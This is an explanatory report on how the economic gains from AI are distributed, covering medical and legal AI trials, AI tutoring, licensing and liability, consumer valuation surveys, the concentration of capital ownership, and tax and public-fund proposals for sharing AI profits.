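When an insurer pays most of the bill, as often happens in medicine, it gets most of the saving. In the table, the insurer saves $1,600 and the household $400. If the patient pays a fixed $30 per visit, the insurer gets the whole saving. Customers get this money only if competition forces insurers to cut premiums. If an employer buys the insurance, the lower premium may become profit or higher pay.

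When the state pays for health care, the savings from AI can go to taxpayers or to treating more people. A lower price doesn't help a patient who waits six months for free care, but she gains a lot if the same budget now pays for twice as many appointments.

### Services people now go without

The last row of the table is misleading, because people who can't afford a service may have the most to gain. A tenant whose landlord refuses to return her $600 deposit might be willing to pay up to $150 for help, but a lawyer charges $500, so she goes without. If the price falls 80% to $100, she saves nothing, since she was spending nothing, but she can now buy help that is worth $50 more to her than it costs. If AI can do the job for $5, she gains $145.

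Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what she pays for it. A cost-of-living index largely misses this gain here because it weights each price by how much people were already spending.

Even consumer surplus can understate the benefit to poor people. A tenant with $150 in the bank can't offer more than $150 to avoid eviction, however much she needs her home.

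Many low-income Americans need legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit Congress set up to fund legal aid, commissioned a survey of about 5,000 American adults for *The Justice Gap Report* (2022). According to PSLS's *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), a summary by a legal aid group, 74% of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in the past year, and 39% had five or more. Low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial problems.

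Lower prices would close only part of this gap. Among people who had not sought help with at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. Some of the others may not have realized the law could help them. A free chatbot could be useful to them too, because someone who would never call a lawyer might still ask it what an eviction notice means.

### Why a good medical AI may not help patients much

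AI can already beat doctors at difficult diagnoses in simulated cases. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which the company described in *Science* in October 2026, requests information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as it works through a case. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

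Each doctor worked alone, although in practice a doctor with a puzzling case can ask a specialist. A case file also supplies clear facts on request, which a frightened patient may not do. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in tests that included past emergency cases.

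The public gets much less from AI than these scores suggest. In a randomized experiment, Bean and coauthors (2026) asked 1,298 people without medical training to work through medical scenarios, some with help from one of three AI models. The models did well alone, but people who used them chose the right level of care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. An updated version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024), which summarizes the experiment, says this happened because users and models exchanged incomplete information and users had difficulty with the models' suggestions.

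A good model can produce poor results if users leave out relevant facts or reject correct answers. Suppose a chatbot names the right condition 90% of the time when it has all the relevant facts, and never otherwise. If 60% of users supply those facts, and 70% of those who get the right answer accept it, only 38% of all users accept the right answer (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7). A model that was always right when given the facts would raise this to just 42%. The original chatbot would reach 57% if it asked better questions, so that 90% of users supplied the facts.

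Medical training doesn't necessarily enable people to use AI effectively. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and coauthors, access to an AI model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, even though the model performed strongly alone.

Many people use chatbots to help decide whether they need a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had asked an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor.

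Bad advice about how urgently someone needs medical care can be dangerous or expensive. *CARE-Bench* cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, understated the urgency of 52% of clear emergencies and overstated the urgency of 65% of cases that people could have handled at home. If a free chatbot sends someone to a $150 appointment she didn't need, its advice leaves her $150 worse off.

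Those were written test cases, and real conversations may go better or worse. Measured failure rates also depend on how the test is set up, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues. Direct evidence is scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found that most articles on chatbots as a source of health information judged the chatbots' answers or asked users for their opinions, while few observed what people did next.

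### A four-cent check on clinicians in Kenya

AI might help patients more if a clinician uses it for them. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tried this with a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As an officer types notes, an OpenAI model checks them for mistakes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but can reject its advice.

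The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, but the doctors who judged the care were independent. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. When clinics later called patients, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

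A randomized trial in 2025 also found better records without clear evidence of better health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 patients for two weeks. A panel of doctors was more likely to approve the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes. But treatment failed (symptoms persisted, for example) for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

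After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimate that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, though the true effect could be anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment may reverse the direction of the result because patients were unevenly spread. At one clinic, for instance, officers with AI saw 329 patients in the trial and officers without it saw 24. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

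The tool cost 4 cents per patient, so even a small benefit would justify it. The trial's best estimate is that it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients. At that rate, preventing each failure would cost $8, plus setup and staff training.

The officers could probably have gained more from it. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 20% and rejected 23%, and the panel thought their response to the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

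The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult, so officers had no extra time to see more patients. We can therefore use the trial to judge the quality of care for people who already reach a clinic, but not whether AI can bring care to people who don't.

### Representing oneself in court

There is stronger evidence that AI has changed what people do about legal problems. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that people suing without a lawyer, called pro se litigants, filed an average of about 23,000 federal lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025.

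Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. They found that the share of cases without a lawyer rose from a long-standing level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The share rose in types of cases that rely on formulaic documents but not in more complex ones, as one would expect if AI were drafting the documents. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that about one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar increase in self-representation using about 2.8 million filings.

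Economic hardship could also lead more people to represent themselves in court. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a critic named Tashea, who points to rising consumer debt and defaults and notes that self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession. But they rose only about 13% between 2007 and 2013, whereas the number in 2025 was 80% above its earlier average, so debt is unlikely to explain most of the recent increase.

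The extra lawsuits have not brought more success in court, as MLex's title indicates. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) reports that the documents reaching a Minneapolis law firm that represents defendants looked increasingly professional but remained legally unsound. Colbert adds that templates and AI can also benefit people by helping them file a complaint that a court will hear rather than dismiss outright.

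Self-represented litigants' use of AI also burdens courts and defendants. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports that Shah and Levy found more motions in each self-represented case, and that they warn filings could overwhelm courts, which need a human judge at every stage. Defendants and their insurers have to pay lawyers to answer longer documents, according to eDiscovery Today's *More Pro Se Filings Because of AI Means Increased Defense Costs* (2026). If a complaint costs $20 to write and $20,000 to answer, a defendant may pay to settle even a bad claim.

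Lawsuits also differ from medicine in that one side's gain is often the other's loss. If a tenant and her landlord both use AI to write better arguments, neither may be more likely to win. AI improves the outcome when it helps someone who is in the right but could not have made the case alone.

Federal lawsuits are a poor guide to the legal problems that low-income Americans usually face. State courts handle most evictions, debt collection and custody disputes, and the poorer party in an eviction or debt case is usually the defendant. The number of people who file federal cases therefore doesn't show whether AI helps tenants avoid eviction.

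### AI as a private tutor

AI tutoring is easier to evaluate than AI medical or legal advice because researchers can take the AI away and test what the student has learned. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed this research in November 2026. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, only 52 met their standard for causal evidence.

They found that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. In an experiment with 211 American undergraduates, those who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI knew more about it than those who used traditional resources, immediately afterward and a week later. Students who asked for explanations retained more of their gains than those who mainly had AI draft their essays.

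Students can also use AI to avoid learning. One study found that after ChatGPT came out, students on a mathematics platform began spending less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They then did worse on the easily pasted problems in supervised tests.

Human tutors often make students keep practicing, and some AI systems do too. In one trial, adding an AI tutor to a mathematics program for American middle school students helped them with the material they practiced, but only when the software required three correct answers in a row before they moved on. In a five-month programming course in Taiwan, 770 high school students all used the same AI tutor. Those whose exercises adapted to their behavior scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI than those who got them in a fixed order. Beginners and students at lower-tier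 schools gained the most.

AI can match some of what teachers do. In German secondary schools, students who got AI feedback on their writing revised it about as well as those who got feedback from teachers.

These results are encouraging for families who can't afford a tutor, but many of the experiments compared AI with textbooks or ordinary software, not private tutors. Most took place in colleges. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens gaps between students, and the research doesn't yet show whether it produces lasting gains.

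### Unequal skill in using AI

In the Kenyan trial by Otis and coauthors, AI advice harmed the weaker businesses, apparently because of which suggestions their owners followed. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) says that stronger entrepreneurs were more likely to carry out advice specific to their business, while weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations. Generic advice to cut prices, for example, may help a shop with too few customers, but if the shop makes 8 cents on each dollar of sales, a 10% cut makes it lose money on every sale.

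*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation of why AI narrows gaps in some studies and widens them in others. Weaker users gain if the AI supplies expertise they lack or takes on a task it reliably does well. The customer support tool that helped novices, for instance, had learned from successful agents' conversations. The Kenyan entrepreneurs, by contrast, got open-ended advice and had to decide what to act on.

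Like the entrepreneurs, members of the public usually have to judge AI tools on their own. An employer can choose a tool, test it and tell staff when to trust it, but nobody does this for a person asking a chatbot about her divorce.

Using AI well takes a different skill from general academic ability. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students, mostly in engineering, spend three days learning about AI models with either ChatGPT or other resources. ChatGPT raised scores on average. Students good at prompting the AI and at filtering and checking its answers gained a great deal, while others gained little or even did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would gain.

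Better design may help less skilled users. Giving students a map of the concepts they needed to learn made their results less unequal. A legal or medical service could similarly guide users through a fixed set of questions instead of giving them an empty text box.

### Licensing and liability

Licensing rules make it easier for people to use AI for themselves than for companies to sell it as a substitute for a professional. An American can generally represent herself in court, with or without a chatbot's help, but only a lawyer can represent someone else. A chatbot can tell a patient that she probably needs an antibiotic, but she still has to pay a licensed clinician to prescribe it. AI may therefore make advice almost free without lowering the price of the services people need to act on it.

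The rules also leave the risk with the user. The New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* describes a Missouri case in which a self-represented litigant was fined $10,000 for briefs containing citations that AI had invented. AI tools carry warnings against relying on them for legal advice unless a qualified person confirms it, but people who can't afford to hire one can't follow that instruction.

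A client whose lawyer makes a serious mistake can often sue for compensation, and part of the lawyer's fee pays for insurance against such claims. Comparing the lawyer's fee with the price of AI therefore exaggerates the saving. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 and would compensate the client for any mistake, while AI costs $20 but makes a $10,000 mistake in 5% of cases. The average cost of using AI is then $520, including $500 for mistakes. AI is still cheaper on average, but one user in 20 loses $10,000, which could ruin a poor household.

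If the law made AI companies pay for these mistakes, they would have a strong reason to make fewer of them, but they would have to charge at least $520. The tenant who can pay only $150 would again go without. Her alternative to the AI's mistakes is the mistakes she would make alone, so the rule may harm people like her even though it protects people who could have hired a lawyer.

The case for licensing is strongest where users can't judge the advice and mistakes are hard to undo, as in a medical emergency. It is much weaker for explaining a lease or checking a tax form.

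### What people say AI is worth to them

One way to estimate the overall benefit to customers is to ask how much money they would accept to give up AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered each of about 1,900 American users a hypothetical payment, randomly chosen between $1 and $500, for going without all AI tools for a month. From the share who accepted at each amount, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50 a month. Across about 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year.

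In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the total to $183 billion because more people were using AI, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

A few people account for much of this value. The median user in the March survey valued AI at only $11.40 a month, and if everyone did, the total would be about $16 billion. About 12% refused even $500. The estimate includes them at $500 each, which contributes roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. Some may value AI at far more, while others may have refused because the question was hypothetical.

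For the clerk who lost $5,000 a year in pay, the average value would offset about $1,500 of the loss and the median about $137. The $172 billion total equals a little over half a percentage point of national income, based on Wolfers's figure of $300 billion per point.

The value does not go mainly to the well-off. The study found no clear link between value and college education, and only a weak one with income. Frequency of use mattered most, with the median value about $37 a month higher for frequent users than for infrequent users.

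They also conclude that consumers receive most of the gains from AI, because $172 billion is far more than the $14.2 billion they estimate consumers worldwide paid the main suppliers in 2025. That comparison leaves out what businesses pay for AI. It also treats free service as permanent, although investors are covering part of the cost. If developers started charging everyone $20 a month, more than half of users would probably stop using AI.

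The survey asked about all AI tools together, so it can't show how much of the value comes from expert help. About 83% of respondents used AI to look up information and 55% for practical guidance, which could range from a recipe to advice on a custody dispute. Nearly half used it for work, so part of what they valued was its help in earning a living. People may also value AI partly because it helps them keep up with others. A student might demand $200 to give up AI while her classmates keep it, but much less if they all had to give it up.

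## Who owns capital, and how AI profits could be shared

A family that owns enough shares can gain from AI even if its pay falls, but most American families own little capital. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Distribution of Income by Source* (2024), the top 10% of families by income receive 78% of positive capital income (the Treasury counts losses separately) and 38% of labor income. The top 1% receive 52% of the capital income and 11.5% of the labor income, while the bottom half receive 2.5% and 14%.

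These estimates rank families by a single year's income, which makes ownership look somewhat more concentrated than it is. Someone who makes $4 million by selling a family business joins the top 0.1% that year, even if she had an ordinary income until then.

In 2025, 56% of families owned some stock, including through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022, according to a Federal Reserve survey described in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026). Only 19% owned shares directly. Half of these direct owners had less than $30,000 worth, but a few very large portfolios raised the average to $524,300.

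In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% held 50.9% of corporate shares and mutual funds and the bottom half held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The Federal Reserve's June *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) put the bottom half at 1.0% to 1.1% in each of the previous five quarters, so the drop to 0.6% probably reflects a revision. These figures understate what ordinary workers own, because the Federal Reserve lists most workplace pensions separately.

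U.S. household wealth of all kinds has become more concentrated. The top 1% hold 32.5% of it, the most since records began in 1989, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). Yet the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that income inequality fell slightly between the 2022 and 2025 surveys. Both can be true because a rise in share prices adds to wealth immediately but counts as income only when the owner sells.

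Ownership also varies with age. Families headed by someone 75 or older are now the wealthiest, while the youngest families' wealth fell between 2022 and 2025, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, the people who miss out on those jobs have few shares to make up for the lost income.

### What a one-point shift does to a family

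Suppose one percent of national income, about $300 billion a year, moves from labor to capital while output stays the same. The table shows the effect if each group's pay falls, and its capital income rises, in proportion to what it receives now. Its family counts come from the U.S. Treasury's *Distribution of Families, Cash Income, and Federal Taxes under 2024 Current Law*.

| Families, ranked by income | Lost pay per family | Extra capital income | Net change |
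|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $460 | $80 | −$380 |
| 50th to 60th percentile | $1,050 | $350 | −$700 |
| 80th to 90th percentile | $2,680 | $1,380 | −$1,300 |
| 90th to 95th percentile | $3,830 | $2,600 | −$1,230 |
| 95th to 99th percentile | $5,780 | $7,240 | +$1,460 |
| Top 1% | $18,300 | $82,200 | +$63,900 |

Only families in roughly the top 5% by income gain on average, which means an income above about $320,000 for a family of two. Families just below that own far more capital than most, but still depend mainly on their pay.

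A small portfolio does little to change this. The top 1% hold nearly $33 trillion in shares and funds, about half of the roughly $65 trillion held by all households. If the whole $300 billion went to these investments, it would add about 0.46% of their value each year, or $140 on a $30,000 holding. A family that lost $1,050 in pay would need nearly $230,000 in shares to break even.

In reality, the losses would be uneven. If AI takes over clerical work, clerks will lose much more than the table shows, and retired people will lose no pay. Automation would probably also raise output. The family in the 50th to 60th percentile has a net loss of 0.9% of income, so output growth of about 1% would make up for it if the gains were shared in the same proportions as today's income.

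### Why taxes on wages may not be enough

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines how governments could raise money if AI replaced much human labor. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in 36% of federal revenue, and individual income taxes, mostly on wages and retirement income, bring in 49%.

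A smaller labor share of income need not reduce tax revenue if the government taxes the owners' gains at the same rate. Combining these proportions with the Treasury's totals suggests that the federal government collects about 21 cents of each dollar of labor income and a similar amount of each dollar of capital income. But it may collect much less of each dollar earned from a new data center. Companies can often deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, as well as the interest on money they borrow to buy it. Korinek and Lockwood note that the tax rate on such an investment can even be negative, which means the government is subsidizing it.

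They also derive a limit on how much a tax on labor can raise:

maximum revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + e × s)

Here s is the labor share and e is the percentage by which people cut their hours when a tax lowers their take-home pay by 1%. If e is 0.5, taxes on labor can raise at most 46% of output when the labor share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%. Federal, state and local taxes in the US together raise about 25% of GDP. Taxes on labor alone could therefore raise that much until the labor share fell to about 29%, but at that point they would have to take nearly 88% of people's pay.

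The formula gives revenue as a share of output. If AI greatly increased output, the state might collect more dollars from labor than it does today.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would start with taxes on consumption, such as sales taxes and value-added taxes (VATs). If a tax adds 25% to the price of everything, a worker who earns $100 can buy $80 worth of goods, just as she could if the state took 20% of her pay. With the same tax, a shareholder who has $1 million can buy $800,000 worth, as if the state had taken 20% of his fortune, which a tax on wages would not reach.

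A steady consumption tax also doesn't penalize saving. If the tax takes 20% of spending and $100 in savings doubles over 15 years, the saver can buy $80 worth of goods now or $160 worth later, so waiting still doubles what she can buy. A 20% tax on capital income would leave her with $100 now or $180 later. She would have less reason to save, and businesses would have less money for machines.

Replacing all American taxes with one on consumption would require a rate of about 37.5%. This would be hard on poor families because they spend nearly everything they earn. Korinek and Lockwood reply that the state can use the revenue to help them, or tax each family's income minus its net savings at rates that rise with spending. Suppose the average family spends $80,000 before a 25% tax, and the state returns the revenue in equal payments of $20,000. A family that spends $40,000 pays $10,000 in tax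 and gains $10,000 overall, while one that spends $400,000 loses $80,000.

If a billionaire reinvests everything, a consumption tax raises nothing from him until he or his heirs spend the money. That delay may be acceptable if the aim is to give everyone a decent living standard, since his money pays for factories and data centers in the meantime, but it is a serious weakness if the danger is that great wealth buys political power. The tax on capital that Trammell and Patel favor would reduce his fortune much sooner.

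### Chatbots for households and AI for businesses

Korinek and Lockwood would, for now, tax AI that households buy for their own use, which is a final service like a haircut. They would not tax AI used in production, such as when an accounting firm uses it to prepare tax returns.

One argument against taxing firms' use of AI is that a tax on production can make them choose wasteful methods. Suppose AI can do a task for $95 that costs $100 by hand. A 10% tax raises the cost of AI to $104.50, so the firm keeps doing the task by hand. The economy uses $5 more in resources than it needs to, and the state collects nothing. Taxes on production can also build up, because a law firm passes the tax on to a supermarket, which then adds it to the price of food. A VAT avoids this buildup by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases.

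The same principle determines their view of the main proposals:

| Tax | What it applies to | Korinek and Lockwood's view |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | Households' spending on services such as AI assistants | Suitable now |
| Token tax | Text or images that AI generates | Suitable now if businesses are exempt |
| Robot services tax | Services such as robotic home cleaning | Suitable now |
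| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mostly for a much later stage |
| Compute tax | Data center hardware or computing capacity | Mostly for a much later stage |

They argue that taxing computing today would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Anthropic, which has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, would benefit if governments took this advice. The company had no input into the analysis, and the underlying argument comes from a 1971 paper by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees.

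A token tax that exempts businesses would raise very little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that consumers worldwide paid the main AI suppliers about $14.2 billion in 2025. A 10% tax on those payments would have raised $1.4 billion, compared with about $4.6 trillion in annual federal taxes. A broad consumption tax can include AI services, but a tax on those services alone would raise too little to replace it.

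Second, the exemption encourages firms to adopt AI that barely saves money. In the simplest task model, automation that saves only 5% lowers the average wage unless capital has time to grow. The tax that wasted $5 in the example might therefore protect workers' pay. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing labor-replacing technology can be worthwhile if compensating workers afterward is costly. They think such a tax would stop working once AI had made most human labor nearly worthless.

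One proposal would tax computing mainly in a hypothetical economy where AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn. Taxes on wages and human spending would miss most of that economy. In the proposal's simplest model, the state should take about 4% of the AI systems' capital each year and let the rest grow. This figure equals the assumed rate at which people discount the future, and it rises to about 11% under another plausible setting.

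### Taxing unusually high profits

In economics, a rent is a return above the minimum needed to make an investment worthwhile. If a chip company would have built a factory for a 10% return and earns 30%, the state can tax the extra 20 points without changing the decision to build. Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on rents to become more valuable as capital's share of income grows, and they list monopoly profits from AI as a possible target.

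Treasury figures suggest that rents could be large. The Treasury classifies $2.1 trillion of the $4.5 trillion in positive capital income as "supernormal," meaning above a normal return. The top 1% receive 61% of this supernormal income, compared with 44% of normal returns, so a tax on rents would fall more heavily on the very rich than a general tax on capital income would.

But high profits can also be a reward for taking risks. Suppose an investor puts $10 into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and one returns $110, so she has made $10 on $100. If the state takes half of the winner's $100 gain, she is left with $60, less than she invested. The state could avoid this by refunding half of her $90 in losses, which would reduce her net tax to $5. Korinek and Lockwood say that treating gains and losses alike is difficult in practice.

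### Public funds and gifts of shares

A government can give more people a stake in capital instead of taxing its owners every year. A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, holds investments on behalf of a country or state. Other schemes give shares directly to individuals, an idea Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital. In a windfall clause, an AI company promises to share its profits widely if they become exceptionally large.

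| Scheme | Who pays | Who owns the shares | When people receive money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund that buys shares with tax revenue | Taxpayers | The state | When the fund is large enough to pay dividends |
| Tax that companies pay in shares | Existing shareholders | The state or individuals | As companies pay dividends or people sell shares |
| Investment accounts for children | Taxpayers or donors | Each child | In adulthood |
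| Windfall clause | The AI company's shareholders | Existing shareholders | Only if profits become enormous |

A fund has to be very large to make much difference to a family. Paying each of the 189 million families in the Treasury's figures $1,000 a year would cost $189 billion a year. A fund that earned 4% after inflation and paid out the entire return would need $4.7 trillion, slightly more than the federal government collects in taxes in a year.

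How a public investment fund redistributes money depends on who pays for it and who receives its dividends. Buying shares does not redistribute anything by itself, because the fund pays what they are worth. If a government taxes wages to buy the shares and later pays everyone an equal dividend, it moves money from current workers to future citizens. The price of an AI company's shares already reflects the profits investors expect, so the fund earns unusually high returns only if AI is more profitable than they think.

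Korinek and Lockwood value such funds mainly as insurance. If AI stalls, the returns are modest, but if AI replaces a lot of labor, the returns rise just as the state loses tax revenue from wages.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a much faster transfer in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value. Every adult citizen would receive an annual payment of cash and shares. After ten years, a company's original shareholders would own about 78% of it. Altman has an interest in the public accepting AI, and his plan would spread the cost across all large companies, not just AI developers.

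Under a smaller scheme that became law in the United States in 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. At 5% a year after inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 by age 18, but it would not help a clerk who loses her job this year.

Windfall clauses may pay out even later, because a company owes nothing until its profits pass the threshold. Making the promise might also help the company argue against a compulsory tax. In Jackson and Kanik's model, profits can at first be too small to compensate displaced workers, so a scheme that depends on enormous profits would pay nothing in the early years of the transition.

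### Lower investment, capital flight and political control

The usual objection to taxing capital, which Albrecht raised, is that investors build fewer machines and wages may fall. Altman's tax would take half the return on shares that earn 5% a year, so companies would have to earn 7.5% for investors to keep 5%. Taxes on consumption or true rents avoid most of this problem, and so does a fund that uses revenue from such taxes to buy shares at the market price.

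Owners can also move capital abroad. If one country taxes computing, a developer can build its next data center in another and serve the same customers. A tax on what households buy is harder to escape, because it applies no matter where the data center is. Korinek and Lockwood still want countries to coordinate, since AI services cross borders easily and two governments might both tax the same sale, or neither might tax it.

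A country can benefit from this mobility if its wealth fund buys foreign shares. In the earlier example, a foreign supplier made $42,000 by replacing a clerk, while the clerk's country lost $2,000. If that country's fund owned 5% of the supplier, $2,100 of the profit would belong to its citizens, though they would have had to buy the shares first.

Political control is a harder problem, because a government that owns part of an AI company also regulates it, and may regulate it leniently to protect the fund. That would leave the public worse off. If the state owns 10% of a monopoly that overcharges customers by $1 billion, the fund gains at most $100 million while customers lose the full billion.

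Politicians may also spend the money on something else. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut the yearly dividend that residents receive from the state's oil revenue fund by about half to help with a budget shortfall. A government can reduce the first danger by holding a small stake in every large company and giving up its votes, but this doesn't stop a legislature from spending the dividends.

Individual accounts are harder for politicians to raid, but owners can sell their shares. Families short of cash would probably sell first, often to people who already own a lot. A ban on selling before retirement would keep ownership spread out, but a 30-year-old who lost her job to AI would then have to wait decades for most of the money.
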